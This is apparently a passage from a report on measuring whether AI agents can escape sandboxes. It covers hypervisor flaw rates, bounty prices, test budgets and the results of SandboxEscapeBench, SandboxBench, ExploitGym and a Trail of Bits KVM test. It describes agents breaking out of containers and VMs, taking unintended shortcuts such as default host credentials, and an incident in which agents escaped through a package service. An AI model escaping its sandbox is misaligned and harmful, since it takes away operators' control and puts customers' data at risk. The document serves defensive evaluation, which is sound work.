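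For a boundary with no history, the engineers could start from the amount of code. Ozment and Schechter's 140 flaws come to 6.6 per million lines. At that density, Firecracker's 50,000-line monitor program would contain 0.33 flaws and QEMU's 1.4 million lines about nine. These estimates are very rough because they cover flaws of every kind, few of which would allow an escape, and because Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between the size of a release's changes and its number of flaws. The Firecracker estimate also excludes any flaws in KVM.

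Most of these doubts don't change the conclusion for a large hypervisor or the Linux kernel. An evaluator should still assume that *w* is well above one half and probably close to 1. Nothing in this record resembles the "strong sandbox" in the invented cases at the start, which had a *w* of 0.01. Removing devices the agent doesn't need can lower *w*. Putting a container inside the virtual machine mostly makes an escape take more work, since both layers probably have flaws. The payroll company's day-to-day protection comes from the difficulty of finding those flaws, which lowers *a*, the agent's chance of finding and using a weakness that exists.

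### Whether human rates carry over to AI agents

Every rate so far depends on how many experts were looking for flaws and for how long. Perhaps a few dozen people can break ESXi, and they choose their targets based on prizes and personal interest. An AI agent is easy to copy and will work on whatever system it faces. The package-service flaws that OpenAI's agents found and Theori's AI-aided discovery of Copy Fail both suggest that searching with AI works. If so, the human rates are a lower bound on how often AI agents will find escapes.

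The opposing view is that defenders have the same tools and can use them first. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium's and Firefox's reward schemes, found that discovering and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find any. If defenders use AI to find and patch the remaining flaws, a base rate from 2025 would be too high for 2027.

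The stock model shows how both could be right at different times. Suppose that search effort against ESXi rises tenfold, that discoveries rise in proportion and that VMware fixes every discovered flaw at once. A flaw's average lifetime drops from four years to about five months. Discoveries jump from 1.4 a year to nearly 14, then fall back towards 1.4 as the old flaws run out, because people can't keep finding flaws faster than programmers create them. The hidden stock settles at about 0.5 instead of 5.5. Until then, an attacker with the same tools can search the whole backlog. In practice, fixes take time, and a delay like VMware's 74 days in 2026 would lengthen each flaw's life by about half.

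The evidence from 2026, including the spring's run of Linux kernel flaws, looks more like the surge than the calm after it. But a burst of discoveries can't by itself show how many flaws remain. Overlap is a better sign, because searchers start to find the same flaws when fewer are left. On the last day of Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026, three of the eight successful entries relied at least partly on a flaw someone already knew about, as did half of the contest's successful attacks on coding agents. OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently picked out code matching four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a small program that many networks depend on. These rates are all well above the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found.

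That is only weak evidence that the supply of flaws is running out. The samples are tiny, and coding agents are new products whose easiest flaws everyone finds first. Overlap also rises when everyone searches with similar models, which may all miss the same things. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied an earlier form of automated search, fuzzing, which bombards software with malformed input. They found that it had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of the memory flaws it is good at finding.

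A better objection to calling the human rates a floor is that contestants practise for months on their own copies of the target, with debugging tools and as many crashes as they like. The payroll company's agent has one live machine, eight hours and perhaps a monitor watching for crashes. An agent with those limits could well do worse than Thach, even if the same model would do better under the contestants' conditions.

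So the engineers should apply the floor to the question of whether a flaw exists and somebody can find it. They would have reason to lower *w* if independent searchers began to find the same hypervisor and kernel flaws as often as they find the same flaws in coding agents, and if vendors began to release fixes within days, but neither has happened yet.

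## Setting the attacker's budget

The payroll company's hypervisor probably has a flaw that somebody could find, so a test's outcome depends heavily on how much effort the agent can spend looking for it. If we know only that an agent failed to escape, the boundary might have withstood months of expert work, or the agent might have run out of tokens just before it would have succeeded. Marchand and colleagues warn that failure at one token limit doesn't rule out a vulnerability. A model that has failed can succeed with more tokens, more retries or more agents in parallel.

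The engineers' second claim includes a budget of eight hours and 5 million tokens per trial, over 200 trials, but they haven't compared those numbers with what a real attacker would spend. Security economists have been trying to estimate that spending since the early 2000s.

### Cost to break

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. The idea comes from cryptography, where people judge a cipher by the price of the cheapest known attack. If nobody can break a system for less than $1,000, it is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money.

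Rewards can bound the cost to break a piece of software from above and below. If a company pays $50,000 for a working exploit, the cost to break was at most $50,000, because a criminal could have bought the exploit for the same price. To get a lower bound, the software's maker offers $50,000 for every new flaw, fixes each one and keeps the offer open. Once the reports stop, people presumably can't find another flaw for less than $50,000. The maker can avoid overpaying by starting low and raising the reward over time, since a researcher who holds out for more risks losing the reward to someone else.

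SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* describes a flaw in the system that Chrome's processes use to communicate, which a researcher reported in April 2025. Google paid its top reward for the report, so escaping Chrome's sandbox cost at most $250,000 that month. This upper bound applied only until mid-May, when Google fixed the flaw.

Hyper-V is the best candidate for a lower bound. Microsoft offers $250,000 for a working escape from it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, Microsoft's largest single reward between July 2025 and June 2026 was $200,000, so apparently nobody collected the full amount that year. By Schechter's reasoning, a Hyper-V escape would cost at least $250,000.

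### Where the reasoning fails

An unclaimed reward can overstate the cost to break a system, because a researcher may search for months and find nothing, or come second and earn nothing. Schechter assumes that anyone who can find a flaw for less than the reward will do so, but someone with a one-in-three chance of winning $60,000 would be unwise to spend more than $20,000 on the attempt. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) treats an unclaimed reward as only an approximation of that cost, because the reward also has to cover the finder's risk and the trouble of making a claim.

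The reward must also be the best offer available. In 2026, Pwn2Own's unclaimed KVM prize was not, because Google was offering five times as much. Ozment points out that finders won't report a flaw to the maker if it is worth more on the black market or if they would rather exploit it themselves. A government that wants to read someone's messages might value an escape far above any bounty.

The offer also has to stay open. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributes this to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports. According to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026), Google had complained of hallucinated bugs as early as March. While a programme is closed, an evaluator can't infer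 anything about what an exploit costs from an absence of claims.

Even a valid bound applies only to the product and conditions that people tested. Ozment notes that makers of complex software often receive a flurry of new reports after release, because customers use it in ways the testers never tried. No vendor's bounty covers the payroll company's firewall rules or the passwords in its package service. Attackers' tools also change, so years without reports before 2026 are weak evidence about attackers who now have AI.

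A thief may use an exploit more than once. Schechter's $1,000 system protects $100 only if the thief can't spread the exploit's $1,000 cost over ten or more thefts. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith study thieves who use one vulnerability against many organisations that run the same software. Ozment's rule is that an unclaimed reward should be at least as large as the value of everything the software protects for all its users combined. If 100,000 agent runs rely on a hypervisor with an unclaimed reward of $250,000, the rule allows only $2.50 of valuables per run. The rule is too strict if the attacker can't reach every run or turn the data into money, but a payroll company's data is easy to sell.

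### What buyers pay

These are public offers for escapes, with the most recent amounts available:

| Boundary | Buyer | Price | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Google | Up to $250,000 | A full chain that takes over the browser's main process |
| Chrome | Pwn2Own, 2026 | $175,000 | A full escape from the sandbox |
| Safari | Apple | $300,000 | Privileged control outside the sandbox, starting from a web page |
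| Safari | Apple | $1,000,000 | The same, but with control of the kernel |
| Hyper-V | Microsoft | $250,000 | A working escape to the host or another guest |
| Hyper-V | Pwn2Own, 2026 | $250,000 | A demonstrated escape to the host |
| KVM | Google | $250,000 | An escape through a zero-day in KVM's part of the kernel |
| KVM | Pwn2Own, 2026 | $50,000 | A demonstrated escape to the host |
| Firecracker | Pwn2Own, 2026 | $100,000 | A demonstrated escape to the host |
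| Linux kernel | Google, 2023 | Up to $133,337 | A kernel exploit, with every bonus |
| Docker | Pwn2Own, 2026 | $60,000 | A demonstrated escape from the container |

Some offers include payments that the headline price doesn't show. Microsoft also pays $50,000 to $200,000 for a Hyper-V escape flaw without a working exploit, depending on the report's quality. In 2022, Microsoft said it had paid one $200,000 award for Hyper-V in the previous 12 months, so researchers had found serious flaws in Hyper-V even though nobody had attacked it at Pwn2Own. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* mentions a bonus of up to $250,128 for Chrome exploits that defeat MiraclePtr, a defence against use-after-free flaws.

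Under an earlier version of its rules, Google offered a base reward of $21,337 for a kernel exploit that worked on its main target. It added $10,000 if the exploit worked at least 90% of the time, $20,000 if it didn't need user namespaces, and $20,000 if the flaw was a zero-day. An exploit that needs to create a user namespace may earn a reward from Google and still be useless in a container with Docker's default filter.

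Buyers pay much less for an attack that stays inside the sandbox. Apple offers $10,000 for running code in Safari's renderer, about 3% of its price for an escape. When it announced the scheme, Apple said its security strategy depends on isolating renderers because they are so complex. Pwn2Own's 2026 price for an attack on Chrome's renderer was 43% of its price for a full escape. The browsers differ, but the gap between these percentages probably has more to do with what each buyer wants than with the labour involved.

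AI has already affected some prices. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that in 2026 Google cut its base reward for a memory flaw in Chrome to $500, with more for flaws that are easier to reach and exploit. The lowest of the three standard rates was $7,000 in 2024, according to SecurityWeek. Google kept its reward for a full chain at $250,000. This suggests that AI has made individual flaws much cheaper to find, while Google still considers a complete escape scarce.

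Brokers also publish prices, but these are best read as advertisements, because a broker can attract sellers and publicity with a large number, then reject an exploit or pay less for it. In March 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $500,000 for an escape from ESXi or Hyper-V. The offer is too old to count as a current price, and outsiders couldn't check whether Zerodium ever paid that much. Still, the offer was twice Microsoft's current bounty, which is a reason to doubt that the bounty is a firm lower bound.

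### The labour behind an exploit

Pwn2Own's organisers publish the prizes but not the hours contestants worked, so it is unclear whether a prize is many times the winner's costs or too small to cover them. Some contestants also compete for publicity, which can be worth more to a security company than the prize money.

The best general estimate of exploit development time comes from Ablon and Bogart's study of a private exploit group, which took a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit after finding an exploitable flaw. At an assumed $2,000 a day for a specialist, 22 days of full-time work would cost $44,000. That excludes the cost of finding the flaw and of searches that failed. The median also covers all kinds of software, so an escape from a hypervisor could take much longer.

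### What agents cost

Agents are far cheaper per attempt. Many runs in SandboxEscapeBench cost Marchand and colleagues about $1 each. At that price, five trials of all 18 tasks would cost about $90 per model. But every task had a planted weakness, so these costs don't include finding a new flaw.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, give costs for that harder job. They ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The model produced several dozen findings, the most serious being a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so an evaluator should budget for the full $20,000. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about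 $10,000 and found several important flaws.

The same model turned known Linux flaws into working exploits that gave it root access. One exploit cost under $1,000 and took half a day, while another cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Both required permission to administer networks, which containers don't normally have. More generally, Carlini and colleagues say the model took hours to write exploits that expert testers said would have taken them weeks.

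There is less evidence on complete escapes. Mythos Preview chained four flaws to escape a browser's sandboxes, but Anthropic hasn't published the cost. The model also found a flaw in the program that runs a virtual machine, which would let a guest corrupt the host's memory, but it could not produce a working exploit. So as of April 2026, no one had published the cost of an AI-built escape from a virtual machine, the boundary that matters most to the payroll company. Stronger models have appeared since, and the cost could be much lower now.

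### A few test runs and a long deployment

A test also covers far fewer runs than an agent will make in use. Suppose an agent would find and exploit a weakness in the boundary in one run out of 10,000. Five trials would have a 0.05% chance of revealing the weakness, and 200 trials a 2% chance. Over 100,000 runs, the operator should expect about ten escapes.

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is the extreme case. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says that the full chain of events used 3 million GPU hours, or about 340 years on a single graphics processor. That would cost $6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This figure is closer to a measure of exposure, because each hour gave an agent another chance to notice a way out. It is not the cost of the exploit, since much of the computing presumably went into the tasks that OpenAI had set, and JFrog doesn't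 say how much went into breaking out. The agents needed no budget of their own, because OpenAI was already paying for the computing.

A $90 test costs about 1/67,000 of that amount. Even this comparison makes the test look stronger than it was, because OpenAI's agents could use one another's notes, whereas each trial in SandboxEscapeBench started from scratch.

### A test budget for 100,000 runs

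Suppose the payroll company plans to offer its coding agent to customers and expects 100,000 runs in the first year, or about 274 a night. The company faces attacks from the agent itself, which has 5 million tokens in each run, and from outsiders who hide instructions in a customer's code. An outsider can spend months preparing an exploit elsewhere and use the agent only to deliver it, so the agent's token limit doesn't protect against this second kind of attack.

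The engineers' first plan was to copy the deployment's conditions. A stronger plan would look like this:

| Choice | Copy of the deployment | Stronger test | What the copy understates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 5 million | 5 million in 2,000 trials and 100 million in another 200 | Attacks that take longer to work out than one run allows |
| Time limit | 8 hours | 8 hours for the short trials, several days for the long ones | Slow work, such as the kernel exploit that took half a day |
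| Attempts | 200 | 2,200 | Rare successes |
| Parallel agents | 20, with no contact | Groups of 20 with shared notes | Agents that find a way to exchange messages |
| Tools | Shell and compiler | Also a debugger, source code, saved security research and a spare copy of the boundary to crash | An outsider's preparation |
| Human help | None | Two specialists for 20 working days each | An outsider's skill |

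At an assumed $2 per million tokens, the short trials would cost up to $20,000 and the long ones up to $40,000. The rate is five times what SandboxEscapeBench's $1 runs imply, which allows for a more expensive model. At $2,000 a day, the specialists would add $80,000, for a total of up to $140,000.

The engineers include both long and short trials because they don't know what kind of weakness they are looking for. In some of Marchand and colleagues' tasks, successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that an agent had to do a minimum amount of work. Longer trials help with these tasks. In other tasks, successful runs ranged from short to very long, so running more trials helps.

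There are still too few attempts to match the deployment. If one ordinary run in 10,000 would escape, 2,000 short trials have only an 18% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 trials and cost $300,000, so the stronger plan gives agents advantages that a deployed agent lacks. If source code and shared notes make success 20 times as likely, 2,000 trials become much more informative. But the engineers can't know the real multiplier, so they shouldn't report the result as if they had run 40,000 ordinary trials.

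The outsider's budget is harder to match. The whole test costs $140,000, a little over half of the $250,000 that Google or Microsoft would pay for a hypervisor escape. If nobody gets out, the engineers can say that the boundary withstood $140,000 of effort, but not that a break would cost an attacker $250,000. They should also report the date of the test, because the same money will probably buy a stronger attack a year later.

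They could get more from the money by leaving the hypervisor's code largely to its maker and to bounty hunters. The base rates already suggest that the code has flaws, and spending another $140,000 wouldn't rule them out. Outsiders have little reason to examine the company's own package service, firewall and settings, so most of the specialists' time should go there.

### Experts, bounties and agents compared

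The public figures allow only a rough comparison of what each method finds per dollar:

| Method | Spending | Result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's bounties, July 2025 to June 2026 | Over $20 million | 2,531 eligible reports | $7,900 |
| Google's live hacking event in Mexico City | $566,000 | 107 reports | $5,300 |
| Pwn2Own Berlin, 2026 | $1,298,250 | 47 zero-days with demonstrated attacks | $27,600 |
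| Google's kernel rewards, 2020 to 2023 | $1.8 million | 42 kernel exploits | $43,000 |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings | A few hundred dollars |
| Mythos Preview on known kernel flaws | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 | One exploit each | Under $1,500 |

The live event's figures come from Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, and the event's total may have risen since. There is no figure for hired experts because security consultancies don't publish what their clients pay per flaw. The closest substitute is the $44,000 estimate above for turning a known flaw into an exploit.

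On these numbers, agents find candidate flaws at less than a tenth of the price of a bounty report. But a bounty's sponsor pays only for successful searches, and researchers bear the cost of the rest. Anthropic's figures include the failed runs on OpenBSD but not staff time or the contractors who checked the model's reports. The published kernel exploits were also selected from the successful attempts. Several thousand scans of Linux failed to produce an exploit that worked over a network, and Anthropic gives no cost for those.

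Checking reports may be the largest hidden cost of a bounty. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, so careful use of a model can produce reports worth reading. Google paused its programme after thousands of strangers sent in AI-written reports without that care. If the payroll company opened its own bounty, it would have to read every report it received and keep enough money in reserve for a sudden run of valid claims.

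The payroll company should buy agents first because they can search the package service and the rest of its setup cheaply and repeatedly. The specialists should then check the findings, try to combine them into an escape, and look for wrong settings that the agents missed. A bounty makes more sense for a hypervisor's maker, which can spread the cost across many customers and fix what people find.

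## Choosing the tasks, and what SandboxEscapeBench found

The payroll company's engineers have a budget for 2,200 trials and must decide which tasks to give the agent. They need some tasks with planted weaknesses to test the agent, and others on their own patched machines to test the boundary. The history of human escapes is a good guide to which parts of the boundary those tasks should target.

### A coverage table

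Boundaries have failed through wrong settings, the container runtime, the kernel, the hypervisor, network services the operator permitted, and host tools, such as file-copying programs, that trust files written inside the sandbox. An evaluator can test each of these layers in three conditions:

- With a *planted weakness*, the evaluator adds a flaw or wrong setting and confirms that it allows an escape.
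- With a *known vulnerability left unpatched*, the evaluator copies a real deployment that has missed some updates, without checking whether they matter.
- A *fully patched target* has every available update and nothing planted.

In each cell below, the first sentence gives what a test can show and the second gives its main limit.

| Layer | Planted weakness | Known vulnerability left unpatched | Fully patched target |
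|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Whether the agent recognises a mistake such as an exposed Docker daemon. The operator may never make that mistake. | Whether a default that the vendor has since tightened matters on this machine. Most bad settings never get a published warning. | Whether the operator's own configuration has a mistake the agent can use. The agent may simply miss it. |
| Runtime | Whether the agent can exploit the software that starts containers. The deployed runtime may give it no opening. | Whether a late update is dangerous. The result expires when the operator updates. | Whether the agent can find a new flaw. A few failures say little about how many flaws remain. |
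| Kernel | Whether the agent can get an exploit to work on this kernel. It may only be remembering a famous one. | Whether the agent can exploit a flaw like Copy Fail before the fix arrives. The next flaw may need different skills. | Whether the agent can find a new way into the kernel. Such flaws can stay hidden for years, so a failure is weak evidence. |
| Hypervisor | Whether the agent can exploit a virtual device once a flaw exists. This says nothing about the vendor's current version. | Whether a gap like VMware's 74 days is dangerous. The result covers only the devices switched on in the test. | Whether the agent can break the outermost layer. A failure means little without a very large budget. |
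| Permitted network services | Whether the agent can turn a package service or proxy into a way out. The real service may have other flaws. | Whether an old version of the service is a way out. Misuse that needs no flaw has no CVE number. | Whether the agent can misuse permitted functions, such as uploads. A stand-in for an outside site may lack the function that matters. |
| Host tools that trust files written inside | Whether the agent thinks of planting a file for a host program to act on. The operator's tools may work differently. | Whether an old copying or parsing tool is dangerous. The operator's own scripts get no CVE numbers. | Whether the operator's scripts trust the agent's files too much. The test is empty if those scripts don't run during it. |

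A test on a fully patched target gives the most useful result in the table if the agent escapes, and the least useful if it doesn't.

The last row includes the evaluators' own software, which is easy to overlook. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which is about protecting coding benchmarks from the agents they test, includes attacks in which an agent sends a malformed file to the program that reads its results. That program is a host tool that handles files written inside the sandbox.

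### How SandboxEscapeBench works

SandboxEscapeBench mostly covers planted weaknesses in settings, runtimes and kernels. Marchand and colleagues built 18 tasks in three layers. Four tasks involve orchestration, the software that manages containers across machines. Eight involve the runtime, including wrong settings such as excessive rights, and six the kernel.

An expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need. Level 1 covers obvious misconfigurations that take less than ten minutes, and level 5 covers kernel exploits and sophisticated runtime flaws that take an hour or two. Two other experts rated the tasks independently. Overall agreement was good, but two of the three raters gave different levels to nine of the 18 tasks.

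In most tasks the agent starts with root access inside a container. It has a command shell and a network connection, but no search tool. The prompt includes the fact that the agent is in a container, the goal of reading a flag on the host, and permission to do whatever the challenge requires. It doesn't identify the weakness the designers planted. The host is a virtual machine, so an agent that succeeds is still confined.

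### The first results

Marchand and colleagues first ran nine models, with five trials per task and 2.5 million tokens per trial. At levels 1 and 2, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 escaped every time. At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of trials. The paper's main account reports no escapes at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 escaping in 18% of its trials and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

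GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 got all their level 3 successes from the same three tasks, two with excessive container rights and one with a kernel flaw. They solved those tasks in four or five trials out of five and failed the other four tasks every time. GPT-5's 40% success rate at level 3 therefore doesn't mean it has a 40% chance of exploiting a typical level 3 weakness on a given try. The paper's full results show the same pattern across the benchmark. In 33 of the 36 combinations of these two models and the 18 tasks, every trial had the same outcome.

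The 95% confidence interval for the 40% (26% to 56%) is too narrow as a guide to other weaknesses because it treats the 35 trials as independent, although they cover only seven tasks. For models like these, a new task is usually more informative than another trial of an old one.

### Hints and tokens

Marchand and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt revealed the planted weakness. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint made both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeed much sooner, so finding the weakness was probably what had held them back. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's search turns up useful information about its surroundings, and that a hint may narrow the search too soon.

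A model can improve at finding flaws and at exploiting them at different rates. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 improved at identifying vulnerabilities but was still well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The payroll company should run its planted tasks with and without hints. A model that succeeds only with hints could still be dangerous if an outsider hides the missing information in a customer's code.

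Each tenfold increase in the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. This trend is an average across many different tasks, so the engineers can't use it to predict success against their own boundary.

### Models that gave up early

Some models stopped well before they ran out of tokens. GPT-5.2 quit early in 92% of the failures that Marchand and colleagues examined, GPT-OSS-120B in 80% and GPT-5-mini in 67%, while Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 also refused four of the 18 tasks in its first reply. It used wording that resembled a refusal later in about 46% of its runs, although models often continued after such remarks.

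On SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of trials, while the older GPT-5 escaped in about 50%. Marchand and colleagues suspect that changes in training weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent. It may also have been less willing to keep going, which would lower its score even if its skills had improved.

ExploitBench, which tests models' ability to exploit Chrome's V8 engine, partly controls for this. In one version, a model that stops too soon is prompted to continue (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). SandboxEscapeBench also sends a message when an agent replies without using a tool, but only to ask it to take the next step or submit its answer. The payroll company should use stronger encouragement in its planted tasks, since it wants to know what the agent can do at its best.

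### Four unintended routes

During development, models found four shortcuts to the flag that bypassed the weakness the task was built to test. In two cases, a model logged in to the host over the network using the virtual machine software's default credentials. One used a default password. The other used a private key that the software's makers had published, and supplied the download address from memory.

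The other two shortcuts used a different kernel flaw from the planted one. Such shortcuts are hard to avoid when a task needs an old kernel, because any kernel old enough to have the planted flaw will have others too. Marchand and colleagues closed all four shortcuts by disabling password logins, replacing the key, removing a kernel feature and taking away one of the container's rights. They then read the records of successful runs to look for more shortcuts.

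An agent that takes a shortcut has still escaped, even though the task no longer measures the skill it was meant to test. The default credentials were a real mistake in the test machines, and the payroll company would want to know if its own machines had the same one. The engineers should record the route as well as the flag, then close the shortcut and repeat the planted task.

### Three overall figures for Opus 4.5

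The revised paper gives Opus 4.5 an overall success rate of 49% in one place and 56% in another, and its full results give 52%. Marchand and colleagues don't explain the differences, but the task-by-task numbers can account for all three:

| Figure | Likely calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 44 successes in 90 planned trials | Success per trial |
| 52% | 44 successes in 84 trials, leaving out missing runs | Success per completed trial |
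| 56% | 10 of 18 tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved with up to five tries |

The paper describes the 56% as a share of "samples", its word for trials, but compares it with Mythos Preview's 100%, which is the share of tasks solved at least once. The comparison is fair on that measure, but comparing 49% with 100% would exaggerate the gap.

The full results list two successes in five trials for Opus 4.5 on a level 5 task, although the main text reports none at that level. Opus 4.5 had found one of the four shortcuts on that task. The two successes may be runs that used the shortcut, which would explain why the main text leaves them out, but the paper doesn't confirm this. Without that task, Opus 4.5 solved nine of 18, or 50%.

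### Saturation within months

Marchand and colleagues later tested four newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original. These are the results for selected models, from the paper's full set:

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
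| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. It failed in 14 of its 90 trials, and the sandbox crashed in all 14, usually because of the agent's own exploit. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure, so the 84% success rate may understate what the model could do with a more stable target.

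Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the following April, so the benchmark went from about half solved to saturated in under five months. Some of the gain came from the larger token limit rather than better models, but the averages in the table don't show how much.

Level 4 was harder for the newer models than level 5. It has only two tasks, one with a reachable network service on the host and one with a host tool that trusts a program inside the container. Mythos Preview solved the first in two of five trials and the second in one of five. No other model solved either. The experts had estimated that each would take about an hour or less, which is shorter than their estimates for some level 3 tasks.

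Two tasks are too few to conclude that agents are weak at this kind of attack, especially since half of Mythos Preview's crashes happened in them. OpenAI's agents broke out through a package service in July 2026, so the payroll company would be unwise to treat its own package service as safe. The benchmark has the least coverage of the two layers that contain most of the company's own unexamined software.

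### What the 18 tasks leave out

SandboxEscapeBench doesn't test hypervisor escapes, attacks through hardware side channels (leaks of information through a processor's physical behaviour), or attempts to persuade the people running the test. Nobody monitors the agent, so it can make noisy attempts without being stopped, and it gets no credit for patience or stealth. A real operator might notice a burst of failed exploits and stop the run.

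Marchand and colleagues also excluded zero-days from the design. New flaws appear and vanish as vendors patch them, whereas a fixed set of known weaknesses lets evaluators compare models. However, a high score doesn't show whether an agent can find new flaws. AISI notes that every successful breakout in the first round used a previously disclosed vulnerability.

The agents were also fairly simple, with no lasting memory, web search or special debugging tools. Marchand and colleagues expect that better-equipped agents might score higher. The payroll company's stronger test plan includes several of these features.

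### SandboxBench

*SandboxBench* fills some of the gaps. It is part of Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, and has 15 challenges. Eight require the agent to escape a container, three to send data out through a restricted network, and four to find planted passwords or keys.

An escape counts only if the agent writes a particular marker to a file on the host. This is stricter than requiring it to read a flag, but not always better. An agent that could read every key on the payroll company's host but couldn't write to it would fail the challenge despite doing serious harm.

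The published results are hard to use. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, all passed the same five of the seven escape challenges with planted weaknesses. Some of the failures came from faults in the test. One of the two challenges that all three models failed required the agent to build a piece of kernel software, but the container lacked the necessary files. Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed a discovery challenge because the designers hadn't supplied the service meant to hold the secrets. The prompts gave hints about techniques, which may be why such different models got the same score.

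Tasks may also have the opposite fault and pass an agent that hasn't escaped. According to Inspect Evals, the scorer for the network challenges looks for a secret in the agent's output. The secret starts in a file inside the container, so an agent could apparently pass by printing it without sending it anywhere. A reference solution for each task, like those in SandboxEscapeBench, would catch tasks that nobody can solve. To catch false passes, the payroll company should also run each task with a script that doesn't escape and check that it fails.

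The eighth escape challenge uses a default container with nothing planted. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't get out, but a single failure against a patched target tells us little. Users can also replace the supplied container with their own, so SandboxBench is a cheap way for the payroll company to check its settings. A result of "Contained" doesn't prove those settings are secure, because the agent may have failed to carry out the attack correctly, according to Inspect Evals.

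### ExploitGym and other kinds of flaw

SandboxBench isn't much harder than the easy half of SandboxEscapeBench. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test, built from 898 real flaws that developers have since fixed. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn that input into an attack that captures a protected flag.

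Of the tasks in ExploitGym, the kernel tasks are the closest to container escapes, because the agent starts in a restricted process and has to take over the kernel to reach the flag. Each kernel task runs in a KVM virtual machine, but the virtual machine isn't the target, so ExploitGym has no hypervisor tasks.

With common defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, including 12 kernel tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved 120, including 22 kernel tasks. No other model solved more than one kernel task. Wang and colleagues then repeated the solved tasks with standard defences on. Mythos Preview solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21, including eight kernel tasks. The defences stopped most of these attacks, but an operator can't count on them to stop every one.

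Agents often captured the flag through a flaw other than the one they were given. Mythos Preview did this for 69 of its 226 flags and GPT-5.5 for 90 of its 210, and Wang and colleagues leave these out of the totals above. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the original. In a few runs it decided the original was hopeless and searched for another flaw.

Those extra flags are arguably the most worrying result for the payroll company, because they show that an agent may not need the weakness an evaluator had in mind. They aren't evidence that it can find flaws in current software, since these programs were old versions and the agent may already have known about their other flaws.

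Not every ExploitGym task has a known working solution, so some may be impossible. A missing solution can't end up in a model's training data, but a low score is harder to interpret than in SandboxEscapeBench, where every task has been shown to be solvable. ExploitGym is also expensive to run, at about $35 per task with GPT-5.5, or roughly $31,000 for one attempt at every task.

Evaluators shouldn't combine scores from different tests just because the tests are all about security. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, puts SandboxEscapeBench in the same category as RedCode, which tests whether agents will write or run code known to be risky. A model could refuse all of RedCode's requests and still be very good at escaping a sandbox.

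### A hypervisor with nothing planted

The most relevant test for the payroll company had no planted flaws and only one target. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a researcher at the security company describes giving OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber the task of reading a flag outside a KVM virtual machine that used QEMU. The researcher updated the software after each round, so the test moved from known vulnerabilities towards a fully patched target:

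| Software under attack | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A host kernel that had missed an update | Januscape, the KVM flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier | The agent built its own exploit, which locked up the host after about an hour. |
| The latest packages from Debian 12 | Two flaws in the library that gives virtual machines a network connection | The agent escaped. |
| QEMU and the network library rebuilt from their latest source code | Three zero-days in QEMU, KVM and the network library, plus a KVM flaw with a fix that hadn't reached Debian | The agent escaped. |

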